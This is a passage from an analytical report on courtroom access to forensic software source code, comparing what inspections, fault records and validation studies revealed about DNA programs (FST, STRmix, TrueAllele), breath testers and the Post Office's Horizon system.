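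Finally, the order needs a rule for sharing information about faults. In the Nebraska case *Simmer*, Cybergenetics disclosed a 46-page log of changes to one part of TrueAllele, in which Adams counted 101 uses of the word "bug". By February 2021, the defence in *Ellis* had not received that log or a newer one. The 101 uses of "bug" may not represent 101 separate faults, and many of the bugs may never have affected a case, but Ellis's experts could not check this without the log.

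Under a better rule, the expert would report a fault to the developer and the judge, and the developer would have a few weeks to reproduce it. The developer would then have to tell every laboratory that used the affected version, and prosecutors would have to tell the defendants. The notice would need to say which samples trigger the fault and how much it changes the likelihood ratio, but would not need to include code. STRmix's makers already publish a summary of the software's faults, so a company can disclose faults without giving up its secrets. The same rule should let reviewers say publicly which tests the terms prevented, so that nobody can present a restricted inspection, like Adams's reviews of STRmix, as proof that the code is sound.

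## What inspections of DNA source code have found

Defence experts have inspected the code of all three main DNA programs. The inspection of New York's FST, which a federal judge ordered in 2016, found the most. The defence team discovered that FST sometimes discarded part of the DNA evidence without notifying the analyst.

### How FST dropped a locus

The New York State Commission on Forensic Science approved FST after the medical examiner's office tested it on 439 mixtures with known contributors. The office began using the program in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately for maintenance, and changed the code before bringing it back in June. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, reports that the office never told the commission about the change. Eugene Lien, an assistant director at the office, later swore that the office didn't have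 to, because the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

The change added a function that ran before FST calculated the likelihood ratio. It worked in three steps:

1. At each locus, it listed every allele that appeared in the sample, including any that appeared in only one of several repeat tests.
2. It looked up how common each of those alleles was in four reference populations (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic) and added up the frequencies for each population.
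3. If the sum reached 97% in any one population, it removed the locus from the calculation for all four.

The frequencies of all the alleles at a locus should add up to 100%, but in FST the total could be higher, partly because the program gave rare alleles a minimum frequency. Matthews and colleagues think the office added the function to work around such problems.

In an invented example, a mixture shows five alleles at a locus. In one population, their frequencies are 30%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 7%, which add up to 94%. In another they are 32%, 26%, 21%, 11% and 8%, which add up to 98%. The second sum is over the limit, so FST ignores the locus even when it calculates the ratio for the first population.

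Dropping a locus has the same effect as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose the other loci together give a ratio of 200. If the dropped locus would have given 0.25, the full result would have been 50, so FST overstates the evidence against the suspect by a factor of four. On the office's verbal scale, that changes the support from "moderate" to "strong". If the dropped locus would have given 4, the full result would have been 800, so dropping it helps the suspect.

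A locus like this usually provides little information. If the alleles in the sample make up 97% of those in the population, about 94% of people (0.97 × 0.97) have only alleles that appear in the sample. But the other 6% have at least one that does not, which is a good reason to think that they did not contribute DNA to the sample, and FST discarded that evidence.

### How the reviewers found the function

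A programmer's comment in the code described what the function did, so it was not hidden. But according to Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, the reviewers first noticed a problem by running the program. They reran one of the office's validation samples, "pen B", and got a different likelihood ratio from the one in the validation study. They traced the difference to the function, which had removed three loci.

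Nathaniel Adams, one of the reviewers, calculated that those loci should have had ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is about 2.2, so in this comparison the function more than halved the total and made the evidence look weaker.

The reviewers needed a working copy to see that something was wrong, the code to find out why, and the old results for comparison. The office had handed over its validation data on paper in 2012, after litigation in another case, *People v. Collins*.

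The office had done little to test the change. *Quantifying the impact of post-validation modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the office's 2011 check compared the old and new versions on twelve samples, only two of which lost a locus. The office added four samples to the check in 2013, and none of those triggered the function.

### How much the function mattered

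The court later made the code public, which let outsiders measure the function's effect. Matthews and colleagues, who included Adams, ran FST with and without the function on the office's own 439 test mixtures. The function removed at least one locus from 104 of them (23.7%). If the mixtures in real cases were similar, it would have affected about 320 of the roughly 1,350 investigations in which the office used FST. This is a rough estimate, because the office made its test mixtures in a laboratory.

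Losing a locus usually made little difference to the result. Matthews and colleagues made 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to the mixtures. In 36 of them, or 2.9%, the result moved to a different category on the verbal scale, and 24 of those moves were towards exclusion.

To test the effect on innocent people, they took 40 of the mixtures that had lost a locus and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed to it. They concluded that the function skewed results towards false inclusion. The function created a false inclusion in five of the 28,000 comparisons.

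But their detailed results show that the function also removed five false inclusions (their text counts four). FST therefore produced 23 false inclusions both with and without the function. Of the 116 comparisons that changed category, 73 moved towards exclusion and 43 towards inclusion. The skew they describe appears in a plot of all the likelihood ratios, but 99% of the comparisons in that plot already gave very strong support for exclusion, so a somewhat higher ratio would hardly matter.

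John Buckleton, the co-creator of STRmix, and several colleagues also studied the function. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) describes the same 97% rule, so the dispute is only about its effect. In *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020) built a near copy of FST's model and applied it to three-person mixtures with five or six alleles at a locus. On average, dropping a six-allele locus was conservative (it lowered the ratio), but dropping a five-allele locus was not. Dropping a locus was usually conservative for suspects with rare alleles, but often not for those with common ones.

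Buckleton and colleagues conclude that the function did not systematically help the prosecution. They still call its behaviour undesirable, because it tended to weaken the evidence against real contributors and strengthen it against other people, though only slightly.

Both groups had an interest in the answer. Buckleton's program was a rival to FST, and he has long argued that reading code is a poor way to find faults. Two of Matthews's co-authors worked for public defender organisations in New York. The two groups' results nevertheless complement each other. Matthews and colleagues show that the function often removed a locus and sometimes changed the result, and Gasston and colleagues show that the change could be in either direction.

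Neither study supports the New Jersey Appellate Division's statement in *Pickett* that FST "was overestimating the likelihood of guilt", or Lien's claim about the methodology. The commission had approved a program that used every locus, but the new version ignored at least one locus in almost a quarter of the office's own test mixtures. A defendant with common alleles would have had good reason to ask for a recalculation with the missing locus, but couldn't have known it was missing.

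### What happened to FST afterwards

The protective order kept other researchers from repeating the test until 2017, when the judge unsealed the code and the reviewers' findings. Matthews and colleagues therefore relied on the published code, rather than the original inspection, for their measurements.

The review probably made FST harder to defend, but the dates don't show that it caused NYC OCME, the medical examiner's office, to replace the program. The Appellate Division wrote in *Pickett* that the review had shown FST to be unreliable and that it "had to be eliminated". But NYC OCME started using STRmix for casework in January 2017, before FST's code became public, and had to validate STRmix first, so it may well have been planning the change before it knew what the reviewers had found.

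In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court criticised how judges had accepted FST, on grounds that would apply even if the program had never dropped a locus. As the Legal Aid Society told the court in *Pickett*, the New York judges held that repeated rulings in favour of a program did not establish its reliability, and that support had to come from scientists "with no professional interest in its acceptance".

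Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two computer scientists who filed a brief in *Pickett*, went further and stated that the discoveries about FST had led to a high-profile conviction being overturned. Later, in *Caneiro*, New Jersey prosecutors accused Heimdahl of mischaracterising this and other examples. The function's measured effects are too small to suggest that it caused many wrongful convictions, although it could have mattered in a case with a low likelihood ratio.

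### The STRmix inspections in *Caneiro*

Adams also inspected STRmix for the defence in *Caneiro*, a murder case. He had three days in November 2022 to examine version 2.5.11, one of the two used in the case, and expected to watch the code as it ran. On the first day, he could not build the program. He asked for more documents and received them that afternoon, but he also needed a licence file. He never got the program working, so he could not confirm that he was looking at the code the laboratory had used.

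His criticisms were therefore mostly about how the developers had worked. He concluded that they had not followed IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, though he thought STRmix came closer to meeting it than any other DNA program. He could not point to a specific place where the code was unreliable.

In his March 2025 ruling, Lemieux gave Adams's opinions "minimal weight". Adams testified that he had asked the developer's local lawyers for help, but the defence had documents, apparently from those lawyers, stating that he had not. Buckleton learned of the problem only from Adams's report, dated the following July. The judge was also troubled that Adams hinted at serious flaws found in earlier reviews of STRmix but could not reproduce them.

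The first criticism is fair, because Adams could have pressed the developer for a licence file or told the court that he did not have one. The second is harder to justify. Adams said that confidentiality terms prevented him from describing what he had seen before, and he had little chance of finding it again without a working program. The failed inspection is not evidence for or against the soundness of STRmix.

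Paul Martin, a computer scientist who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, had more success. He also ran into trouble with version 2.8.0, but solved it after contacting the developer. He then did a static review of both versions. Martin described this as a survey of the code's overall quality and said he had not been "bug hunting". He had "surfed across all of it" and read some parts closely.

Martin considered the code professional and well written. His main concern was that he saw no sign the developers had tested version 2.5.11 with unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, or integration tests, which check whether the pieces work together. He also found the requirements document odd because it seemed to have been written after the program.

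His other concern was large numbers. A computer sets aside a fixed amount of space for a number, and if the number outgrows that space, the program may continue with a wrong value. Version 2.8.0 had a feature called SafeMath to guard against this, which version 2.5.11 lacked.

STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, the developers' public list of coding faults, includes a fault of this kind. In versions 2.4 to 2.7.0, which include the 2.5.11 used in *Caneiro*, the program could not count past 2,147,483,647 steps in its random search. An analysis that went further usually stopped with an error message, but occasionally it finished with the wrong weights, which typically made the ratio too low. Martin's quick reading therefore identified a real weakness, though one that the developers had already fixed in later versions and that was more likely to help a defendant than to harm one.

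Lemieux found Martin credible and gave his opinions significant weight, but called them mostly "superficial impressions". The defence blamed restrictions on the inspection for the lack of a dynamic review, but the judge found that Martin had not run the code because the defence had not hired him to. Heimdahl, the third engineer, had read only the requirements documents. He testified that STRmix was "not ready for prime time", and the judge gave that opinion minimal weight.

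The judge declined to exclude the results over the missing tests. He decided that IEEE 1012 was not binding, partly because STRmix differs from the safety-critical systems for which engineers reserve the strictest standards. He reasoned that brake failure causes an immediate crash, whereas a lawyer can cross-examine the expert before a jury hears STRmix's result.

This is a weak argument for requiring less testing. A cross-examiner can't expose a fault in a plausible number without a reason to doubt it. The judge had better evidence in the known-sample tests and the laboratories' own validation work, which bear directly on how often STRmix gives misleading results.

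### The TrueAllele inspection in *Ellis*

The inspection of TrueAllele in *Ellis* produced even less. When one of the reviewers testified in *Anderson*, still bound by the protective order, he identified no relevant fault from the inspection.

There may have been no serious fault to find, but the inspection provides little evidence either way about TrueAllele's accuracy. The *Ellis* reviewers could not build the code, so they could not run a sample, notice a surprising result and trace it through the code, an approach that had worked with FST.

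### Who found the faults in STRmix

Critics of STRmix have sometimes credited code inspections with finding its known faults. In *Pickett*, the Appellate Division attributed their discovery to a 2015 disclosure of the code and wrote that independent reviewers had uncovered false results in 60 cases. Later in the opinion, it accepted that testing had come first.

The dates show that the later passage is right about the best-known fault. In December 2014, Queensland's health department noticed that STRmix gave slightly different likelihood ratios for the same person, depending on whether an analyst made a direct comparison or searched a database. Buckleton and colleagues report that the developers released a corrected version within two weeks, so an inspection in 2015 could not have discovered the fault.

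The figure of 60 cases came from a newspaper and is misleading as a count of false results. According to Buckleton and colleagues, the likelihood ratio changed slightly in 23 of the cases and stayed the same in the other 37, partly because Australian laboratories report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion. In its 2021 response to *Pickett*, STRmix gave a slightly different figure of 24 amended statements, all issued before the cases came to court. A check of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found that the fault had occurred in only 22.

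But the episode also raises some doubt about testing. The fault had been in the program since 2012. Buckleton and colleagues think that a code reviewer could not have found it and that ordinary testing would probably have missed it too. It came to light because an analyst compared two numbers that should have been identical.

STRmix also gave a breakdown of the 14 faults that it knew about in February 2021:

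| How the fault came to light | Found by users | Found by the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone noticed an unusual result in ordinary use | 2 | 1 |
| Someone repeated the program's calculations separately | 3 | 8 |

By this count, the developers found nine of the faults and users found five. That conflicts with the defence's account of *Caneiro*, which says Buckleton testified that users had caught all the published faults. The user who found three faults by repeating calculations was probably Steven Myers, a scientist at the California Department of Justice. Buckleton told the court that Myers had found three faults by reproducing every step of STRmix's calculations in Excel.

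Outside experts had inspected STRmix's code three times by then. None found a fault that affected its performance, although the developers now know that some were present. This is good evidence that a short inspection can miss faults, at least those with small or occasional effects.

Adams's 2015 review is a possible exception. The Appellate Division quoted a Washington judge's finding in *State v. Fair* that Adams had identified potential issues that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". STRmix replied that he had never testified to this. In the transcript it quotes, Adams agreed only that he had learned things from the code that were important for understanding how the program worked and that he could not have learned elsewhere. Confidentiality terms kept him from describing them, so nobody else can judge whether any was a fault.

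New Jersey prosecutors, seeking to appeal against *Pickett*, complained that the court had emphasised the errors in STRmix and FST without acknowledging how they were found. The complaint is justified for the court's early passages about STRmix but not for its reasoning about FST. Defence experts noticed the dropped loci by running FST, but they could run it only because a judge had ordered access, and they needed the code to explain why the loci were dropped.

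### What kinds of fault reading can catch

By May 2024, STRmix's list had grown to 15 faults that could affect the likelihood ratio. The examples below show how much they vary.

| Fault | Versions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every analysis started between midnight and 1 a.m. used the same starting point for its random numbers | Before 2.3.07 | Affected only multiple analyses started in that hour |
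| The program mishandled samples in which several unknown contributors had missing alleles at one locus | Before 2.4.08 | Usually changed the ratio by less than a factor of 10 |
| The setting that corrects for shared ancestry could change unexpectedly | 2.6.0 to 2.6.2 | The report showed the wrong setting, so a reader could spot it |
| A peak that an analyst had entered twice could count twice as a stray allele | 2.0 to 2.6 | Changed the weights and the ratio in rare circumstances |

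The developers describe most of these effects as minor, which is reasonable for a ratio in the billions. But in STRmix's trial of the correction for missing alleles, one ratio fell from 114 to 0.2, which changed the result from evidence that the person contributed DNA to weak evidence that they did not. A jury is unlikely to convict on a ratio of 114 alone, but a change like that could matter when the other evidence is weak.

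Buckleton and colleagues describe 18 faults in STRmix and two open-source programs, Lab Retriever and EuroForMix, and report that testing or use revealed every one. They accept that their sample is not random. They knew about these faults through their own work, which involves a great deal of testing, while few outsiders have spent long with the code. The record shows that testing finds faults, but it is a poor guide to what an expert could find with enough time, the code and a working program.

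Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will find its mistakes. Anyone could read the code of Lab Retriever, which treated any probability of drop-out below 5% as exactly 5%. But Buckleton and his colleagues, working with one of the program's developers, found the fault only when they tried to reproduce the result for the simplest possible sample, with one contributor and no missing alleles.

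EuroForMix had a more serious fault. For one person who had contributed to a four-person mixture, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 60 quintillion, while EuroForMix gave about 0.02, which counted as evidence that the person had not contributed. Buckleton and colleagues compared the programs locus by locus. At one locus, both of the person's alleles were clearly visible on the chart, so any ratio below 1 there had to be wrong. A tester can therefore sometimes recognise a wrong likelihood ratio, even though nobody can state the true one for a whole mixture.

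EuroForMix's main developer, Øyvind Bleka, then found the cause. The program always added an entry for alleles missing from the sample, even at a locus where none were missing. Buckleton and colleagues reran 13 four-person mixtures with the corrected version. The ratios changed by a factor of more than 1,000 in 9 of 52 comparisons with true contributors and 718 of 3,198 comparisons with other people. The researchers struggled to understand the mistake even after Bleka directed them to the right part of the code.

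Other mistakes are much easier to find by reading the code than by testing the program. STRmix used to choose the starting point for its random numbers by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. In the hour after midnight, the hour is zero, so the result was always zero. A programmer reading that line might notice the problem in seconds, while a tester would have to start several analyses during that hour and recognise that their random numbers were the same. The function in FST was also easy to read, and Buckleton and colleagues agree that a code review could have found it.

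## What inspections of breath testers and the Post Office's accounting system found

DNA software may be an unusual case, because nobody can state the true likelihood ratio for a mixture. Breath testers and accounting systems are easier to check. A technician can test a breath tester with a sample of known alcohol content, and a shopkeeper can count the cash in the till. Litigation over these systems shows that records of a system's faults sometimes reveal more than its source code.

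### The Alcotest code in New Jersey

The fullest public account of a breath tester's code is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). The case began with 20 drivers in one county and concerned Draeger's Alcotest 7110. Draeger at first refused to show its code, so Michael Patrick King, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to hear the evidence, had to rely on tests with samples of known strength. After four months of testimony, he found the device reliable.

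Draeger then joined the case, and the court sent it back to King so that experts could examine the code. The justices ordered the review because constitutional rights were at stake, though they saw considerable force in the argument that a machine's inner workings matter little if it keeps giving the right answer. The defence hired Base One Technologies and Draeger hired SysTest Labs, according to a defence lawyer quoted in Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess*.

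The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, in which alcohol produces an electric current. A driver normally gives two breaths, and the machine reports the lowest of the four readings, dropping the third decimal place. If the results from the two breaths differ too much, the driver gives a third, which makes six readings. But the program had reserved space for only four, and the resulting error, called a buffer overflow, corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading had been the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

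In an invented example, a driver's first breath gives 0.110 and 0.109, the second 0.081 and 0.079, and the third 0.082 and 0.081. The second and third breaths agree, so the correct result is their lowest reading, 0.079, which the machine should report as 0.07. Because of the error, it reports 0.08, the legal limit in New Jersey. The error was usually small, since readings have to agree closely to count, but it could change the outcome for a driver near the limit. The court estimated that up to 5% of people would ordinarily need a third breath.

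Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found the error in a review done only because the defence had asked for the code. Tests with known samples could easily have missed it, because a stable test solution gives matching readings and the machine would rarely reach the calculation for a third breath. Defence experts fear the same kind of fault in DNA software.

Neither side's reviewers noticed that the machine sometimes adjusted its fuel-cell readings. Fuel cells react more slowly as they age, which makes their readings too low. When the machine detected this, it raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between that reading and the infrared one. For example, it could raise a fuel-cell reading of 0.076 to 0.078 if the infrared reading was 0.084. Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code, mentioned this near the end of his testimony. The court accepted the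 adjustment as sound, although it contradicted Draeger's claim that the two measurements were completely independent.

The defence's expert reported thousands of programming errors. Of the four main issues the court considered, only the buffer overflow could produce a wrong result. Another was how the machine averaged its infrared readings during a breath. It averaged the first two, then averaged that result with the third, and so on, which gave the last reading half of the weight. Schneier, in *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector*, repeated the defence's complaint that this was incorrect and called the code "terrible". The court thought the method sensible, because the last air to leave the lungs best reflects the alcohol in the blood. This seems to strengthen Bove's objection in *Anderson* that a count of likely errors is weak evidence about a program's results.

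The problem that could have affected the most drivers was that the State had doubled the amount by which readings could disagree before the machine rejected them. This was a setting rather than a coding mistake, and King criticised it in his first report, before anyone had examined the code. The court restored the narrower range and told the State to recheck every pending case in which the driver had given two breath samples. In the court's example, the readings were 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. They average 0.086, so all four had to lie between 0.081 and 0.091. The 0.080 reading was too low, so prosecutors could not use that test to prove that the driver was over the limit.

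The court held that the Alcotest was reliable if the State and Draeger met several conditions:

- The State had to recalculate every three-breath result in the pending cases, using a formula based on Shaffer's.
- It had to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year, and give defendants twelve documents about the machine's calibration and upkeep.
- Future reports had to show the software version, and the State had to give detailed notice of any changes.
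- Draeger had to offer defence lawyers and their experts training at a reasonable cost.

The court refused to require any particular programming standard. It also declined, for the time being, to appoint an independent company to review later versions.

### One review for thousands of drivers in Minnesota

Minnesota's dispute over another breath tester, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, lasted six years. *Breath Tests* (Denning, 2013) traces it to a driver who asked for the source code in 2006. The state's Supreme Court ordered the code's release the following year, partly because the state's request for bids had required that Minnesota own the copyright in the code (*Minnesota Court Orders Release of Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code*, 2007). A buyer that insists on such a term can prevent much of the argument over trade secrets that has delayed access to DNA software.

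In 2009, the court limited access to defendants who could show that the code would help them. It granted access to Timothy Brunner, who had provided evidence of what an analysis might reveal, and denied it to Dale Underdahl, who had not, according to MPR News' *Court allows challenge to breathalyzer's reliability* (2009). New Jersey's court later made a similar distinction between *Pickett* and *Ghigliotty*.

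Once the state disclosed the code, drivers across Minnesota challenged their results, and the Minnesota Supreme Court assigned all the challenges to one trial court. The judge there found the numerical readings reliable and barred drivers from raising the alleged code defects again at their own trials. But he found that one version of the software was unreliable when it reported a "deficient sample", and he required other evidence, such as an officer's observations, to support that report. This mattered because Minnesota can treat failure to give an adequate sample as refusing the test, which is itself a crime.

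The Supreme Court upheld these rulings in June 2012, with three justices dissenting. MPR News' *Minn. court says Intoxilyzer is reliable* (2012) reported that more than 4,000 cases then went back to the local courts.

The cost of a review discourages individual defendants from paying for one, and hearing the challenges together largely solved that problem. But a driver could not later argue that one of the alleged defects had affected their own test in an unusual way. The majority held that this did not deny drivers a fair trial. A better rule for DNA software would settle general questions about the code once, but let a defendant show that a known fault affects a sample like theirs.

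### Calibration records in Massachusetts

A breath tester with perfect code still gives wrong readings if nobody calibrates it properly. The Massachusetts Office of Alcohol Testing was responsible for calibrating the state's Alcotest 9510, a different model from New Jersey's. Insurance Journal's *Massachusetts High Court to Weigh Fate of 27,000 Drunk Driving Cases* (2022) reports that the office failed for years to maintain the machines scientifically and routinely withheld evidence that would have helped defendants. This came to light when a group of drivers jointly challenged the machine in *Commonwealth v. Ananias*.

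Lindsay Hallinan took a breath test in October 2013 that gave a result of 0.23, almost three times the legal limit. The following month, she admitted that the prosecution had enough evidence to convict her. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court let her withdraw that admission because of the office's misconduct, without requiring her to show that her own reading was wrong.

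The ruling allows defendants in an estimated 27,000 cases between June 2011 and April 2019 to ask for relief. Most of the tests had no calibration problem, according to WBUR (2023), and the court did not overturn all the convictions. The Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update* explains that defendants may now presume serious government misconduct, but those who pleaded guilty must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so if they had known about the misconduct.

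New Jersey had a similar problem in 2018, ten years after *Chun*. The state's Supreme Court found that results from Alcotest machines calibrated without a check by an accurate thermometer were not reliable enough to use. The omission put more than 20,000 tests in doubt, although the earlier review had found the software acceptable. The twelve documents that *Chun* required included a certificate that the thermometer was accurate, but it didn't show that anyone had used the thermometer.

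These cases suggest that a defendant facing DNA evidence should ask for the laboratory's records as well as the developer's code. In *Caneiro*, too, the STRmix result changed because of the laboratory's practice, not the program.

### Horizon and the presumption about computers

The British Post Office kept its branch accounts on a system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of the branches. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally required the sub-postmaster to make it up, and it prosecuted many of them itself. The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

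Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, concluded that this rule served "no useful purpose", and the Post Office also wanted it removed. After Parliament repealed it, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A sub-postmaster could challenge the presumption in principle, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults.

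At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data and more information about Horizon's problems, and asked the court to halt the case because they had not received it. The court refused, and the jury convicted her. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

The records came out in a civil case that more than 500 sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office. Fujitsu's support staff kept a "known error log" that described recurring problems, their symptoms and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log, but the claimants eventually got it, along with records of individual incidents. Their expert used these documents to connect faults with unexplained shortfalls. By the 2019 trial, the two sides' experts agreed that there was strong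 evidence of at least 12 faults that had left lasting errors in branch accounts. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It relied on the judge's findings and on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. By early 2024, courts had quashed about 100. In May 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds more with a single law, without reviewing each case, so the total number of quashed convictions doesn't show how many shortfalls Horizon caused.

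Fault records have limits as well. Before Horizon, the Post Office used a simpler program called Capture, and fewer than 30 people may have convictions based on it. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office at first had no information about Capture, so campaigners had to piece together how it worked. The first of these cases has reached the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office is opposing it. In June, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that the Capture convictions are unsafe.

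### Attempts to change the presumption

In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on the presumption. In response, PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic research project, proposed requiring prosecutors to show that software is reliable. The level of scrutiny would vary across three tiers: complex probabilistic systems, partly automated tools, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. DNA software would presumably face the closest scrutiny.

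In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Her amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let a court accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

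The committee that writes those rules approved a draft in May for ministers to discuss with the peers who took part in the debate. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern that requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly could have severe consequences. The concern is reasonable because almost every prosecution uses phone records or emails, but Chakrabarti's amendment would not have required proof where nobody disputed the evidence. The draft is meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so it would leave the presumption in place.

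Reversing the presumption would not have been enough to help Misra. The prosecution could have called a Fujitsu engineer to say that Horizon worked, but her lawyers would still have needed the fault records to question him effectively. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how anyone could contest a computer's output "without having proper access to the system". The draft rules might encourage earlier questions about computer evidence, but a defendant will still need disclosure to answer them.

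### Code, calibration data and fault records compared

| System | What challengers obtained | What they learned | What happened to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcotest 7110, New Jersey | Source code | One error could raise results based on three breaths | The State had to recalculate those results |
| Intoxilyzer 5000EN, Minnesota | Source code | Numerical readings were reliable, but "deficient sample" reports were not | Readings stood; the other reports needed supporting evidence |
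| Alcotest 9510, Massachusetts | Withheld calibration records | The state office had maintained the machines badly and hidden evidence | About 27,000 people could ask to reopen their cases |
| Horizon, Britain | Known-error log and incident records | Faults had created false shortfalls | Courts and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions |

Records of faults and calibration changed the outcomes of far more cases than source code did. They also cost less to use, because a lawyer can search a log for the problems a client reported before paying an engineer to read thousands of lines of code.

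But such records would be less useful for DNA software than the comparison suggests. Sub-postmasters reported problems because they knew how much cash they had, and a failed calibration is obvious when a breath tester misreads a solution of known strength. When a likelihood ratio is plausible but wrong, nothing alerts the laboratory, so it may never record the fault. Examining the code and running new tests matter more in that situation, as they did for the locus that FST dropped.

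The cases are also a poor guide to how often inspections find serious faults, because inspections that find none are seldom reported. Suppose experts inspect 50 systems and find a serious fault in 5. If all 5 of those inspections become public but only 5 of the other 45 do, half of the public inspections will have found a serious fault, compared with 1 in 10 of all inspections. Coverage of a single review can also be selective. The *Slashdot* headline about the Alcotest used the word "mess", though the court found only one error that could change a result.

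Horizon and the Massachusetts laboratory became well known because so much had gone wrong, so they can make serious faults seem more common than they are. Other faults can stay hidden, because prosecutors can drop a case before a damaging finding becomes public, and confidentiality terms can keep a reviewer quiet. The code reviews in New Jersey and Minnesota are probably a better guide to a typical inspection, because the courts were going to publish a ruling whatever the experts found.

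## What validation studies show and where they stop

Judges who admit a DNA program's results without its code usually rely on validation studies. These studies are the best evidence of how often a program points to the wrong person, but only for samples like those the researchers tested.

### How a validation study works

Researchers mix DNA from people whose profiles they know, then use the program to calculate likelihood ratios for those contributors and for people who did not contribute. They count false inclusions and false exclusions, in which a contributor gets a ratio below 1, and divide each count by the number of comparisons to get an error rate.

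In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), all at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied this design to 428 DNA mixtures from a public dataset, each from two, three or four people. They compared each mixture with everyone who had contributed to it and with an equal number of non-contributors picked at random from a set of real American profiles, making 1,257 comparisons of each kind. STRmix gave a ratio above 1 in 17 of the non-contributor comparisons (1.35%), and the highest was 587. The open-source program EuroForMix did so in 209.

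Riman and colleagues considered the two programs similarly good at telling contributors from non-contributors, so STRmix is not necessarily 12 times better. A program can rank people in the right order and still give too many non-contributors a likelihood ratio slightly above 1, so the number of false inclusions depends heavily on the cut-off.

The test was also easier than casework in one respect, because the researchers gave both programs the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate. In the FBI laboratory's study of STRmix, the false inclusion rate was 0.1% overall but 1.7% when analysts assumed one contributor too many, according to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender.

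Developers run validation studies to show that their method works at all. Each laboratory then runs its own to show that the program works with its staff, equipment and settings, and to decide which samples are too difficult. STRmix's developers published their study in 2016. The public defender's office points out that it covered only 31 samples, that no contributor supplied less than 9% of the DNA, and that it did not test relatives. Lemieux replied in *Caneiro* that the published article was a summary of more data. He also accepted that the developers had tested each later version, although journals had little interest in publishing the results.

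An American standard requires laboratories to test the range of samples they plan to analyse, but it sets no pass mark. An auditor checks whether the laboratory did each type of study, not how well the program performed.

### What the Virginia study counted

Perlin had helped write most of the peer-reviewed studies in *Anderson*. For an error rate, Bove relied on a 2014 study that Perlin carried out with Virginia's state laboratory.

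*TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* covers 72 criminal cases in which TrueAllele had produced 101 matches. The samples came from real crimes, so nobody knew for certain whose DNA they contained. To measure false inclusions, the researchers generated 10,000 random profiles for each of three populations and compared them with the 101 profiles that TrueAllele had inferred from the evidence. Of the 3.03 million comparisons, 133 gave a likelihood ratio above 1, a false inclusion rate of just under 0.005%. Only one ratio was above 1,000.

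This is good evidence that TrueAllele rarely links random strangers to samples like these. But the researchers left out ten comparisons that had not produced a match, so the rate applies only to samples informative enough to produce one. They also built the random profiles without regard to family ties, so the rate does not apply to a contributor's brother or cousin.

They also could not count false exclusions without knowing the true contributors. They argued that the low rate of false inclusions made it safe to treat the 101 matches as genuine. That is reasonable if the only alternative contributor is a random stranger, but a study with known samples would not have needed the assumption.

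### How many strangers should get a high ratio

If a program calculates its ratios correctly, a simple rule limits how often a non-contributor can get a high one. Take every possible set of peaks, x, that would give a person a ratio of at least t. By the definition of the ratio, each of these is at least t times more probable if the person contributed than if they did not:

P(x | contributor) ≥ t × P(x | non-contributor)

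Now add up both sides over all these sets of peaks. The total on the left is a probability, so it cannot be more than 1. The total on the right is t times the chance that a non-contributor gets a ratio of t or more. Dividing by t gives:

P(LR ≥ t | non-contributor) ≤ 1/t

So at most 1 non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. The results of both studies fit this rule. It allows about two of the 1,257 non-contributors in the NIST researchers' study to reach 587 with STRmix, and one did. It allows about 3,000 of the Virginia comparisons to reach 1,000, and only one did.

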